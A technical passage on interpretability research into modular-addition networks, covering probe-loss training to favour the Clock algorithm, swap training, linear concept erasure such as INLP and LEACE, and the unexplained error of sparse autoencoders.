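Both checks are easy to apply to modular addition. A researcher could train the map only on swaps in which neither input has a = 2, and then copy the part for a from 2 + 4 into 3 + 5. If the map is a rotation that has found the planes of the circles, the network should output 0, which is 2 + 5 mod 7, because the point for 2 lies in the same planes as the others. A map that works as a lookup table would have no entry for 2. Repeating the test on an untrained network would show whether the map can produce the right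 sum even when the network has not learned addition.

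## Training with probe losses to favour a known algorithm

Researchers usually run probes and swaps on a trained network. If they know an algorithm for the task, they can also use these tools during training to push the network towards that algorithm. They would then know part of the network's computation in advance, which should make any other features easier to study. The simplest method is to add a probe's error to the training loss, as an auxiliary probe term, so that training changes the network itself to make a chosen variable readable.

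### The loss and its gradient

Let z₁, …, z_m be an algorithm's intermediate variables and h the activation at one layer. Each variable has a linear probe with weights w_j and a constant b_j, and the probe's error is e_j = z_j − w_jᵀh − b_j. For each training pair, the loss is

L = L_task + λ(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_m²).

L_task is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and λ sets how much readability counts.

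Gradient descent with step size η changes w_j by 2ηλe_jh, as it would for a probe on a frozen network, but here the gradient also continues into the network. If h could move freely, the same step would change it by 2ηλe_jw_j, which is along the probe's direction and moves the probe's output towards its target. Suppose h = (0.5, 0.2), w = (1, 0), b = 0 and the target is 0.62. The error is 0.12, so with ηλ = 0.1 the step moves h to (0.524, 0.2). In practice, training moves h by changing the weights before the probe. The inputs share these weights, so h moves roughly this way on many inputs at once and can't be adjusted for one input at a time.

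The weights after the probe get no gradient from the probe term, because they don't affect h. Only the task loss trains them, and it can be equally low whether they use the chosen variables or something else.

With a learned probe, the variable can appear along any direction and at any size. The network could store it at a hundredth of its normal size, and the probe could compensate with weights a hundred times larger. A fixed probe, whose weights the researcher chooses before training, requires the variable to appear in particular directions and at a particular scale. *RST* (2026) shows how different these requirements are in variational autoencoders, networks that compress inputs into codes and then reconstruct the inputs from those codes. In one run, a learned auxiliary head read one set of labels from the code with 40% accuracy, but a fixed readout reached only 6%. A fixed probe gives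 the researcher more control, but it may force the network into an arrangement poorly suited to the task.

When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. When λ is very large, the network will tend to build the variables first and learn the answers later. A wide network can often satisfy both terms, so λ probably matters most early in training, while different frequencies are still competing. The researcher can lower λ to zero partway through and check whether the variables remain. If the term is reversed, so that the network learns to make a linear probe fail, a nonlinear probe may still be able to read the information.

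### Targets that separate the Clock from the Pizza

No published study seems to have added probe terms like these to a modular addition network, so the design below is a proposal. It uses Nanda and colleagues' transformer, with p = 113 and 128-dimensional activations before the hidden layer.

A probe loss that targets a circle in the embeddings would have almost no effect on the network if the probe is learned. There are only 113 embeddings in 128 dimensions, so a linear probe can fit any target, including (cos wa, sin wa), even when the embeddings are random. The probe's error would soon vanish, and the loss would stop changing the network. A fixed probe could produce real circles, but these wouldn't favour either algorithm, since Zhong and colleagues describe the same circular embeddings as the first step of both.

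*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) makes a similar point about networks that generate an image of the answer from images of a and b. Periodic features somewhere in such a network aren't enough to show that it adds by combining angles. The network should also multiply a factor from a by a factor from b. The study found the separate factors in the attention layer and their products in the feed-forward layer, just before its nonlinear function.

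A term that favours the Clock should therefore reward the products cos wa cos wb and sin wa sin wb at the input to the hidden layer. In a pure Pizza, a linear probe at that point explains none of the variance in either product, for the same reason that it can't read cos w(a + b). Over the full table, the best linear probe predicts zero, with a mean squared error of 1/4 for each product.

Each product is an equal mixture of cos w(a + b) and cos w(a − b), up to sign, so if a Clock kept only the point for a + b, the probes would explain half the variance in the products. A researcher who cares more about the Clock's result than its individual steps could use cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b) as targets instead.

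The same targets are much less useful after the hidden layer. By then the Pizza has computed the point for a + b multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. If a signal is cos w(a + b) times a factor f that varies independently of a + b, a linear probe for cos w(a + b) can explain a share of the variance equal to the squared mean of f divided by the mean of f². For the Pizza's factor and large p, this is (2/π)² ÷ ½, or 81%. A probe can explain even more of the variance in the two products, about 88%, because the Pizza's neurons also encode the factor itself, which closely follows cos w(a − b).

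Another option is to reward an amplitude that doesn't depend on a − b, because Yip and colleagues note that the Clock's answer scores lack the Pizza's factor, which does. The researcher could read a point for a + b at each frequency after the hidden layer and penalise variation in its distance from the origin. But the doubled frequencies that repair a Pizza also even out its amplitude. With a repair of strength 0.42, the share of variance that a linear probe explains rises from 81% to 99%. An amplitude target would therefore penalise a plain Pizza but accept a well-repaired one.

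### Can attention supply the products?

Placing the probe targets before the hidden layer avoids this problem, but attention then has to do the multiplication. A rough calculation shows how it could do so and why this might be difficult.

An attention head gives each number a score u and copies a value v from it. Ignoring the third token in the input, the head's weight on a is a sigmoid function of u(a) − u(b). When the scores are close, this is roughly ½ + ¼(u(a) − u(b)), and the head's output is

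½(v(a) + v(b)) + ¼(u(a) − u(b))(v(a) − v(b)).

If v is a point on a circle, the first part is the midpoint from the Pizza algorithm. The second part contains products of a function of a and a function of b. For instance, if u and v are both cosines at frequency w, the second part includes −½ cos wa cos wb.

Each head can copy many values at once but has only one score function u. In this approximation, a linear probe needs two heads per frequency to read both cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b) exactly. Five frequencies would need ten heads, and the transformer has four, so its probe error might never reach zero, even if the network used attention to multiply as well as four heads allow. A researcher could add heads. They could also target only two frequencies, but the network might still use the Pizza algorithm at others.

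The best starting point may be a network that could learn either algorithm. Zhong and colleagues varied how strongly attention depended on the input, and found that networks learned the Pizza algorithm at one end of the range and the Clock algorithm at the other. A network with fully constant attention cannot meet the targets before the hidden layer. Near the middle of the range, a probe term might be enough to change which algorithm the network learns.

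### A readable copy that the network never uses

If the probe term works perfectly, a linear probe can read the Clock's point at all five frequencies. These points take up ten dimensions, two for each frequency, which leaves 118 of the 128 free for another algorithm. A Pizza with five frequencies needs only ten, so the network could hold the Clock's variables in one set of directions and compute every answer from midpoints in another. Both terms of the loss would then be close to zero, and neither would push the network to compute its answers from the Clock's variables.

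Weight decay might encourage the network to use the Clock's variables for its answers. The probe term already forces the network to compute these variables, so using them would let it drop the weights that build the midpoints. But this pressure is weak, especially if a learned probe lets the network keep its copy of the variables at a very small scale. A fixed probe, or weight decay on the probe's own weights, would at least prevent that.

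A network can also represent variables without using them when its training loss has no probe term. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) studied a transformer on an arithmetic task with a known formula. They could read the formula's intermediate results with linear probes, which suggested that the network computed the formula in stages. They then used interventions to find a route from one of the inputs to the output. The intermediate results didn't travel along that route, though the network might still use them by another.

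Training a network to predict intermediate results can also lead it to use them. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) trained Qwen language models to track a state that changed at each step according to the rules of one of two groups, Q₈ or D₈. Two versions were trained on the same text, which included the intermediate states, but only one was trained to predict those states as well as the final answer. The researchers then edited the current state inside the model. In the version trained to predict intermediate states, the next state agreed with the edit 80% of the time for Q₈ and 91% for D₈. In the version trained only on final answers, agreement stayed at chance, although the current state was perfectly readable because it appeared in the text.

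This success doesn't carry over directly to probe terms. The model had to output each new state, and the natural way to compute it was from the previous one. A probe term trains the network only up to the layer where the probe reads the variable, so later layers don't have to use that variable.

### Checking which variables the network uses

Deletion and swaps can distinguish a Clock that the network uses from an unused copy. To delete a set of directions, the researcher replaces each of the activation's coordinates along them with its average. In the table, "the ten directions" hold the Clock's point at five frequencies, just before the hidden layer. The swap uses 3 + 5 as the base and 2 + 4 as the source, both modulo 7.

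| Check | Result if the network uses the Clock's variables | Result if the copy is unused |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the ten directions | accuracy collapses | accuracy doesn't change |
| Delete everything else | accuracy stays high | accuracy collapses |
| Swap the ten directions | the answer becomes 6 | the answer stays 1 |

The probe term might also add a Clock circuit without fully replacing the Pizza circuit, because McCracken and colleagues note that Zhong and colleagues found both circuits in the same network.

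The researcher has to delete directions here, because deleting whole frequencies, as Nanda and colleagues did in *Progress measures for grokking*, would remove both a Clock and a Pizza that share a frequency. Fitting a new probe after the deletion is also useful, because the directions that a probe reads may differ from those that store the variable.

Even if the network does use the variables, the chosen target may not be the reason, because any extra loss changes the gradients and the size of the weights. The researcher therefore also needs control targets. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) is the closest existing study and a good model for these controls. It trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition with a contrastive loss, which pulls the activations for some input pairs (a, b) together and pushes others apart. The main version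 pulled together pairs with the same a + b. One control used pairs with the same a − b, and another used random groups of the same sizes, which the network could only memorise.

The researchers concluded that an extra loss helped if features of the general solution could satisfy it, even if the loss grouped pairs by the wrong rule. The extra loss also made the weights two to three times larger overall. To test whether this explained its effect, the researchers reproduced the changes in weight size without the extra loss, and none of 15 runs generalised.

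This loss is close to an amplitude target, because a pure Clock maps all input pairs with the same answer to one point and a Pizza doesn't. But the study was about how long the network takes to generalise, not whether it uses a Clock or a Pizza.

For a probe term, the equivalent controls would use the points for a − b, or randomly reassigned points, as targets. The a − b target is especially useful because it combines the same products as the a + b target, but with different signs. If it produced just as many Clocks, the researcher could conclude that rewarding multiplication was enough.

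Each comparison needs several runs from different random starting weights, because a network that learns the Clock algorithm in a single run could easily have learned it without the probe loss. Ideally, each run with the probe term would have a matching run with the same starting weights and λ = 0.

### Training on swaps

Interchange intervention training, introduced in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022), deals with the unused copy directly by penalising wrong answers after a swap. At each step, the researcher copies the part of the activation assigned to a variable from a source into a base, and trains the network to give the answer the algorithm gives after the same swap. In the example above, a network with an unused copy would still answer 1 when the correct answer is 6, so its loss would be high.

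Unlike the gradient of a probe term, the gradient of this loss reaches the layers after the swap. It also reaches the earlier layers twice, once through the base and once through the source. If the loss is zero for every pair of base and source, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. For p = 113 there are 163 million pairs, so the researcher would train on a sample.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂", where true is 1 and false is 0. It has two hidden neurons:

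h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂.

The network outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ − 1 is above zero, which is correct for all four inputs. A probe could read x₁ perfectly from h₁, which is at least 0.45 when x₁ is true and at most 0.05 when it is false. But suppose we copy h₁ from a source input where only x₁ is true into the network's run on a base input where only x₂ is true. The algorithm's output is "true", because x₁ is true in the source and x₂ is true in the base, but the network outputs "false", because 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05. Over all swaps of either neuron, the network's output matches the algorithm's in 26 of 32 cases (81.25%). A single training step on the swap above raised this to 100%.

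The paper also tested probe loss terms, training linear probes together with the network. In one task, MNIST-PVR, each input is a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit indicates which of the other three is the answer. The training grids never had certain digits in certain places, such as a 1, 2 or 3 in the top right, but the test grids did. In the other task in the table, ReaSCAN, a network reads a command and plans a route to an object in a grid world, and the tests used new combinations of attributes. All figures are percentages on test data.

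| Test | Ordinary training | Probe terms | Swap training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-PVR, correct answers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.9 | 96.0 |
| MNIST-PVR, correct after swaps | 20.6 | 20.5 | 94.9 | 96.6 |
| ReaSCAN new colours, correct answers | 56.0 | 76.9 | 74.1 | 80.4 |
| ReaSCAN new colours, correct after swaps | 44.3 | 68.4 | 70.6 | 70.7 |
| ReaSCAN new sizes, correct answers | 41.7 | 39.5 | 65.7 | 74.8 |
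| ReaSCAN new sizes, correct after swaps | 35.6 | 45.8 | 65.2 | 75.3 |

On MNIST-PVR, most of the successful version's advantage over probe terms seems to come from its additional swaps of activations between places in the grid, which allowed the network to learn that a digit means the same thing everywhere. Without those swaps, accuracy fell to 0.09%. Moving the images themselves between places, without swapping any activations, gave 90.9%. Training with probe terms used a separate probe for each place and never included a digit in a forbidden position.

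The ReaSCAN results are more encouraging for probe terms, which raised the accuracy after swaps by 24 points on new colours, almost as much as swap training did. The network must therefore have used more of what the probes could read. Probe terms helped much less with new sizes, so whether a network uses a variable that a probe term has made readable seems to depend on the variable as well as the method.

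In the third task, the language model BERT labelled the logical relation between two sentences. Training on extra examples that recombined parts of sentences gave perfect accuracy without swaps but very low accuracy after them, so correct answers alone don't show that a network follows the algorithm. Swap training brought both accuracies close to 100%, provided the variable was in layer 6 or later. In MNIST-PVR, by contrast, layers close to the output didn't work, so the right layer for the variable evidently depends on the network and the task.

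### Combining swaps and probes for the Clock

Swap training alone wouldn't favour the Clock over the Pizza. If a Pizza's midpoints at five frequencies fill the ten chosen directions, swapping them transfers everything the later layers need, so the network gives the source's answer. The Pizza therefore passes, because the algorithm predicts the same answer when the researcher swaps a + b.

A fixed probe on the same ten directions would exclude it. If the probe's error is zero, the ten coordinates are determined completely by the Clock's point, with no room for a midpoint. If the swap loss is also zero, the later layers get the answer from those coordinates and nothing else. The combined loss would be

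L = L_task + λL_probe + μL_swap,

where μ sets the weight of the swap loss. Geiger and colleagues got their best results in the table by combining the two kinds of loss, although they weren't trying to choose between algorithms that give the same answers. Even then, the combined loss would settle only what the hidden layer receives, and a researcher would still have to check how attention computes it.

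Swap training will align a network with any mistakes in the causal model, as Esponera and Cinà (2025) warn in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*. They trained networks to predict blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, using a simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration as the causal model. To fit the network's structure, they compressed the simulator's steps in time and removed some terms. Swap training still gave lower errors at 30, 45, 60 and 120 minutes after a meal, with the clearest gains at 30 and 45 minutes. But the patients were simulated too, so the tests couldn't reveal errors in the simulator.

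Favouring one algorithm in modular addition doesn't risk imposing wrong answers, because the Clock, the Pizza and the school method are all correct. But if a network learns the Clock under this loss, that isn't evidence that a network would learn it in ordinary training. High accuracy on the swaps used in training isn't independent evidence either, so the researcher should hold out some bases and sources for testing.

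### After the extra loss ends

If a network relies on a variable, it should keep the variable when the extra loss stops. An experiment posted on a forum used variables from Domineering, a board game in which one player places vertical dominoes and the other horizontal ones. The experimenter divided a 16 × 16 board into 16 sectors and trained small networks to predict the value of the position, the next move, and each sector's number of legal vertical moves minus its number of legal horizontal moves. They then copied each small network into the first three layers of a larger one and trained the larger network without the sector targets.

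After training, a linear probe at the third layer explained about 33% of the variance in the sector values, averaged over three seeds, compared with 28% in large networks that started from random weights. The gap had shrunk during training, and two curves fitted to it gave different predictions about whether it would eventually disappear. Most of what the sector targets had added was therefore gone, as one would expect if the larger network had little use for it. The experimenter measured only whether a probe could read the sector values, not whether the network used them, so the remaining five-point difference might also come from an unused copy of them.

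Another forum post, *Training a transformer to compose one step per layer*, describes an algorithm that was learned without probe losses and lasted better. The task was to combine up to six symmetries of a triangle in order. A network could do this one step at a time or memorise a table of 6⁶ = 46,656 results. Standard transformers always memorised the table when they had to predict every token in the sequence, but some learned at least part of the step-by-step method when the loss covered only the final answer. The author suggests that this left the other positions free to hold intermediate results. Networks that had learned the method kept it even when the loss covered every token again.

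Deleting intermediate results tested whether one network worked in steps and another had memorised the table. Each intermediate result has to exist by a certain layer and isn't needed afterwards. Setting the activations to zero after that layer left accuracy at about 100% in both networks, while doing so at that layer ruined only the network that worked in steps. Even with the best settings, success depended on the seed. In an easier version of the task, with plus and minus signs, the networks took a shortcut by counting the minus signs.

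Adding a probe loss for the Clock could lead the network to use the Clock to compute its answers, or only to store a copy of the Clock's features that its output doesn't depend on. Lowering λ to zero late in training would be an easy extra test, because weight decay should gradually remove an unused copy.

### Losses that only make modular addition easier

Several other losses help networks learn modular addition without favouring either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) added penalties for breaking commutativity (a + b = b + a) and associativity, and networks generalised sooner. Both algorithms are commutative, so the commutativity penalty can't separate them. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) scored answers by distance, which produced almost perfect circles in the embeddings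 and removed the grokking delay, but both algorithms start from a circle.

Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2025), in *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, wanted networks to add many numbers at once, as some attacks on modern cryptography require. They used an angular embedding, which represents each number as a point on a circle, and trained the network to output the point (x, y) for the answer. A network with no idea of the answer minimises its squared error by outputting the centre of the circle, and in hard cases training got stuck there. For an output (x′, y′) they therefore used the loss

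α(x′² + y′² + 1/(x′² + y′²)) + (x − x′)² + (y − y′)², with α = 0.0001.

The first part becomes infinite at the centre and is smallest on the circle. With this value of α, a network that has learned nothing does best when its output is about 0.1 from the centre, where it is far from the circle but still has a definite angle.

Networks trained with this loss, on data that contained more zeros, could add up to 128 numbers. For 16 numbers modulo 257, 99.8% of answers were within 0.5% of the modulus, compared with 1.3% for ordinary training. The extra zeros seem to have mattered more than the loss, because accuracy was negligible without them. The loss penalises the Pizza algorithm if the distance from the centre is left uncorrected, because its target is a point at distance 1 for every input. But the networks could correct the distance within their four layers, so the loss doesn't determine how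 they add.

In *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026) left the inputs unchanged but sometimes asked for the sum modulo a larger number, Kq, instead of q. For example, 3 + 5 + 6 + 2 + 4 = 20, which wraps around twice modulo 7 to give 6. With K = 4 the modulus is 28, so the sum doesn't wrap around and the answer is 20. If a share r of the targets uses the larger modulus, the average number of wraps falls to about (1 − r) + r/K of its usual value. With r = 0.4 and K = 6 this is two thirds, about the same reduction as from adding zeros. Using 100,000 examples with 16 numbers modulo 257, the method reached 93.0% accuracy, compared with 11.8% for Saxena and colleagues' approach.

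Kikuchi and colleagues added at least eight numbers and used K from 4 to 9 in their main experiments. For two numbers and K = 2, the extra target would be the ordinary sum a + b, which is the first variable in the school method. In angular form with k = 1, it would be the point at angle w(a + b)/2, which is the direction of the Pizza's midpoint, apart from its sign. A loss designed only to make learning easier might therefore also favour the school method or the Pizza algorithm.

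## Testing whether the remaining features are linear

Suppose a probe loss has worked, and swaps confirm that the network uses the Clock's variables. With five frequencies, these variables are ten numbers per input, and they explain part of the 128-dimensional activation before the hidden layer. The remaining activation may contain nothing of interest, or other features that the network uses and stores linearly or nonlinearly.

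### Removing the known features

A test for these features has five steps.

1. Freeze the network's weights and record the activation h for all 12,769 pairs.
2. Put the ten known features in a vector z, and use least squares to find the matrix B and constant c that bring Bz + c as close as possible to h.
3. Subtract the fitted part to get the remaining activation, r = h − Bz − c.
4. Run the later layers with r deleted or exchanged, and see whether the answers change.
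5. Look for features in r, first with linear probes and then with nonlinear ones, and score them on held-out pairs.

Engels and colleagues used a similar loop on language models. They fitted known functions of the input to the activations, inspected what the fit did not explain, and added a new function when they saw a pattern.

Least squares leaves r uncorrelated with every coordinate of z, so a linear regression can't recover z from r. But r can still contain nonlinear functions of z. Suppose the layer also stores cos 2w(a + b), and the doubled frequency isn't among the five. The term equals 2cos² w(a + b) − 1, so it adds no new information, but the fit leaves it in r. With a full table, a researcher can remove all such functions by averaging r over the 113 pairs with the same answer and subtracting that average from each, so whatever is left must depend on more than the answer.

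### Does the network use what is left?

Three runs of the later layers help to answer this.

| Activation that the later layers receive | If they use only the known features | If they use only the remaining activation |
|---|---|---|
| Bz + c | accuracy stays high | accuracy collapses |
| r + c | accuracy collapses | accuracy stays high |
| Bz + c, plus r from another random pair | the answer stays the same | the answer follows the other pair |

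If accuracy stays high after each deletion separately, either part can produce the answer without the other, as a Clock and a Pizza circuit running in parallel could. If accuracy collapses after each deletion, the network needs both parts.

The first run deletes r, which gives the later layers activations unlike any they received in training. This could cause errors even if r held no features. The third run helps check for this by exchanging r instead, which keeps r realistic, although its combination with Bz is still new.

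Nanda and colleagues in effect did the first run on the hidden layer of the transformer with p = 113. Keeping only the ten directions for a + b lowered the loss, so the rest of that layer had been raising it slightly. That result doesn't cover the input to the hidden layer, where a Pizza network's midpoints would be.

### Linear erasure

The subtraction above needs the value of z for every input. Linear erasure instead finds one fixed function of h that removes a concept, so it can run inside the network without labels.

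Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The researcher trains a linear classifier with weights u to detect the concept, then removes the direction it uses:

h → h − u(uᵀh)/(uᵀu).

This makes the first classifier useless, but another can often still detect the concept along a different direction. The researcher therefore trains a new classifier on the projected activations, removes its direction too, and repeats until no classifier does better than guessing. For a yes-or-no concept, each round removes one dimension.

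*LEACE* (2023) replaced the repeated training with a formula. It starts from a theorem that if every class has the same mean activation, no linear probe can beat a constant prediction under any convex loss, and that the converse also holds. The first direction has a short proof. Because the loss is convex, a probe's average loss on a class is at least the loss it would get by always giving its average output for that class. If the classes have the same mean activation, a linear probe has the same average output for each of them, so it can't do better than a constant.

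LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the class means equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

h → h − M⁺QM(h − h̄).

Here h̄ is the mean activation. M rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, Q keeps only the directions that correlate with the concept, and M⁺ undoes the rescaling. If a linear probe can read the concept perfectly, LEACE removes exactly what the regression removes. Otherwise it has to remove more, because it has no access to z.

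An example shows how the methods differ. Let z and n be independent, each either 1 or −1, and let the activation be h = (z + n, n). We want to erase z and keep n. A linear probe can read z as h₁ − h₂, so INLP first removes the direction (1, −1).

| Method | Activation afterwards | Mean squared change | Can a linear probe still detect z? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (n + z/2, n + z/2) | 0.5 | yes, with an AUC of 0.75 |
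| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 | no |
| Removing the difference between class means | (0, n) | 2 | no |
| LEACE | (n, n) | 1 | no |

INLP destroys n along with z. The method in the third row needs only one projection. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that this method guarded word vectors against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and that it changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less.

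This kind of damage can change a study's conclusion. *LEACE* compares two methods by erasing part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and affected the model's predictions most at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions and affected them most at layer 11.

They also erased parts of speech from every layer of larger language models. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method called SAL. Erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. They noted that using SAL alone would have made them overestimate how much the model relies on parts of speech. Similarly, an erasure method that removes too much from a modular addition network would exaggerate the importance of the known features and leave less of the activation to study.

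The researcher also has to choose whether to erase the ten Clock coordinates or the answer as a label with 113 classes. Erasing the coordinates removes ten dimensions. Erasing the label could remove up to 112, because it removes all linear information about a + b at all 56 frequencies. For numerical features such as cosines, LEACE's guarantee covers only probes trained with squared error.

### What survives erasure

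Linear erasure can leave a feature stored as distance from zero unchanged. In the earlier example, where x is −3, −1, 1 or 3 and the property is present at −3 and 3, the mean is 0 both with and without the property. LEACE therefore changes nothing, and a quadratic probe can still detect the property. The two classes formed by the four corners of XOR also have equal means. In the BlueDot classifier, the linear probe for "country" was at chance, so LEACE would probably change that layer very little.

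Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove gender from the vectors of 7,500 words with a male bias and 7,500 with a female bias. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. They point out that this is expected, since INLP guards only against linear classifiers.

Even the linear guarantee has limits. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that it holds only for the data used to fit the eraser, and that equal class means don't force every linear score to an AUC of 0.5. For example, suppose four positives have x = 3, −1, −1 and −1, and four negatives all have x = 0. Both means are 0, but ranking inputs by −x gives an AUC of 0.75. The first limit matters less for modular addition, where a researcher can fit the eraser on the full addition table.

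A concept can also remain detectable within subgroups after erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* used LEACE to remove information about whether a chest tube was present from representations of chest X-rays. Classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

The Pizza's factor would produce the same effect in modular addition. After the hidden layer, suppose one direction carries f cos w(a + b), where f = |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. The average of f is about 0.64, so the regression removes 0.64 cos w(a + b) and leaves

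(f − 0.64) cos w(a + b).

This accounts for 19% of the signal's variance and is uncorrelated with cos w(a + b) over the whole table. But f is constant among pairs with the same a − b, so a linear probe trained only on those pairs can read cos w(a + b) perfectly. A researcher might mistake this for a new nonlinear feature, but it is the known feature, whose strength varies with a − b.

Erasing nonlinear traces is harder than erasing linear ones. *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a neural network as the probe and uses its gradients to move each activation to the probe's decision boundary, but a different probe may still recover the concept. *LEACE* reports that earlier nonlinear erasers built for one family of functions generalised poorly to others. The paper conjectures that a general solution is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, since a network could in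 principle store a concept in encrypted form. So if nonlinear probes find nothing in the remaining activation, that result applies only to the probes the researcher tried.

### Why every activation is a sum of linear features

Suppose the researcher wants to claim that everything left in the activation is linear. In one sense this is always true. A neuron's activations on the full table are a list of p² numbers, and the two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites any such list exactly as a weighted sum of p² waves. Collecting the weights for all the neurons gives

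h(a, b) = v₁φ₁(a, b) + v₂φ₂(a, b) + … + v_Nφ_N(a, b), with N = p².

Each wave φ is a function of the input, so it could count as a feature, and each has its own direction v. The formula also holds for a network that has random weights, has memorised the table, or uses an onion code.

The case p = 2 has four inputs and four waves: 1, (−1)ᵃ, (−1)ᵇ and (−1)ᵃ⁺ᵇ. The last of these is XOR. A layer with one neuron that computes the product ab has the activation

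ab = ¼[1 − (−1)ᵃ − (−1)ᵇ + (−1)ᵃ⁺ᵇ].

XOR is one of the linear terms in this sum, but a linear probe on the neuron explains only a third of XOR's variance. A probe for each of the other two non-constant waves also explains a third of that wave's variance. The three shares add up to 1, the number of dimensions in the layer.

That total follows from the geometry of the waves, which are at right angles to one another when we treat them as lists of p² numbers. Linear probes can read only a subspace of such lists, and the share of each wave they explain is the squared length of its projection onto that subspace. Over a complete set of waves, these shares add up to the subspace's dimension. For p = 113, there are 12,768 waves apart from the constant, and the subspace for a layer of 512 neurons has at most 512 dimensions. On average, a linear probe can therefore explain at most 512/12,768, or about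 4%, of each wave. This limit applies to every layer of 512 neurons, whatever it has learned.

So the activation can be a sum of 12,769 linear terms even though most of those terms are almost unreadable. For the claim to mean something, it has to meet three conditions:

- A few features account for the activation.
- A linear probe can read each feature separately on held-out inputs.
- The network uses the features.

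The known part of the p = 113 transformer does well on all three tests. Linear probes on its hidden layer explain at least 93% of the variance in each of the ten Clock coordinates, far above the 4% average. Nanda and colleagues found that only 20 of the two-dimensional Fourier components had much weight in the answer scores. A weighted sum of five Clock formulas, one per frequency, explained 95% of the variance in all 1.44 million scores. Deleting the five frequencies ruins the network's answers. The remaining activation should have to pass the same tests.

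The number of frequencies a network uses depends on the kind of network. McCracken and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple networks with one hidden layer used all ⌊n/2⌋ frequencies for modulus n. For a modulus of 113, that would be 56 frequencies and 112 waves in a + b, which is still under 1% of the total.

The result also depends on which waves the researcher uses. Networks trained to multiply modulo p seemed to need all the frequencies until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed one with waves suited to multiplication. This method lists the numbers as powers of a fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5, so multiplying the numbers only requires adding the exponents. With the numbers in this order, the network's embeddings had only a few strong frequencies, and its neurons fell into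 clear groups. A remaining activation that seems to use many frequencies may therefore use only a few when the numbers are listed in an order that nobody has tried.

### What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

Researchers don't have a list of known features to subtract from a language model's activations, so they usually use a sparse autoencoder. It rebuilds each activation from a few vectors in a large dictionary, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. They then treat the autoencoder's error, which is the original activation minus the rebuilt one, as the remaining activation.

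Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear map from the activation to the error on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others. Depending on the autoencoder, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance. An autoencoder that misses a plane of the activation space would produce an error that is partly linearly predictable, since the missing part is a linear function of the activation.

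They called the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers, when the autoencoders were made larger but the number of active features was fixed, the nonlinear error stayed about the same size while the linear part shrank. Larger autoencoders therefore seem to reduce the linear part by learning features that smaller ones missed, but they may never remove the nonlinear part.

Three further tests compared the two parts:

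| Test | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|
| Variance that a new autoencoder, trained on this part, failed to explain | about 54% | about 59% |
| Interpretability of the new autoencoder's features | about 5 points higher | about 5 points lower |
| Effect on the model's loss | roughly in proportion to size | roughly in proportion to size |

The last row shows that the model uses both parts. The first two rows suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer ordinary linear features, but the differences are small.

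Nonlinear error can also come from linear features. Suppose the model stores one feature linearly, with strengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, and the autoencoder outputs zero for strengths below 2.5 and reconstructs the rest exactly. The error is then 1, 2, 0 and 0. The best linear fit explains 45% of its variance, so the remaining 55% would count as nonlinear error even though the feature is linear.

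Engels and colleagues partly tested for this by using a slower but better method to choose the feature strengths. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, which makes a poor choice of strengths a less likely explanation. But this method was limited to the same number of features for each activation, about 60, so it also left out weak ones.

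### Adding products of features

If the missing part contains products of features, a model that includes such products should explain it. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) tests this on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B. It trains an autoencoder with 50,000 features together with two components that take those features as input. One adds linear combinations of the features, and the other adds products of pairs of features.

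The joint model's reconstruction error was 41.3% lower than that of the autoencoder alone. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the linear component. To test the effect on behaviour, Claflin replaced the language model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how far its next-word probabilities moved. The linear component reduced this distortion by 50.9%, the products by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%, only one percentage point more than the linear component alone.

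Claflin also looked for a product of features that affects the output. Among 7,500 candidate features, one responded most strongly to combinations of formal and emotional language. Changing it altered the scores of four groups of words in a way that wasn't the sum of separate effects for formality and emotion (p = 0.027). Neither a control feature nor the linear component had such an effect. This evidence is weak because it rests on one selected feature and a modest p-value. The inputs that activated such features most were also mainly punctuation and words like "that". Claflin interprets the results as two kinds of encoding, but they fit better with a mostly linear layer that the first autoencoder described incompletely.

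### A test of sparse linear structure

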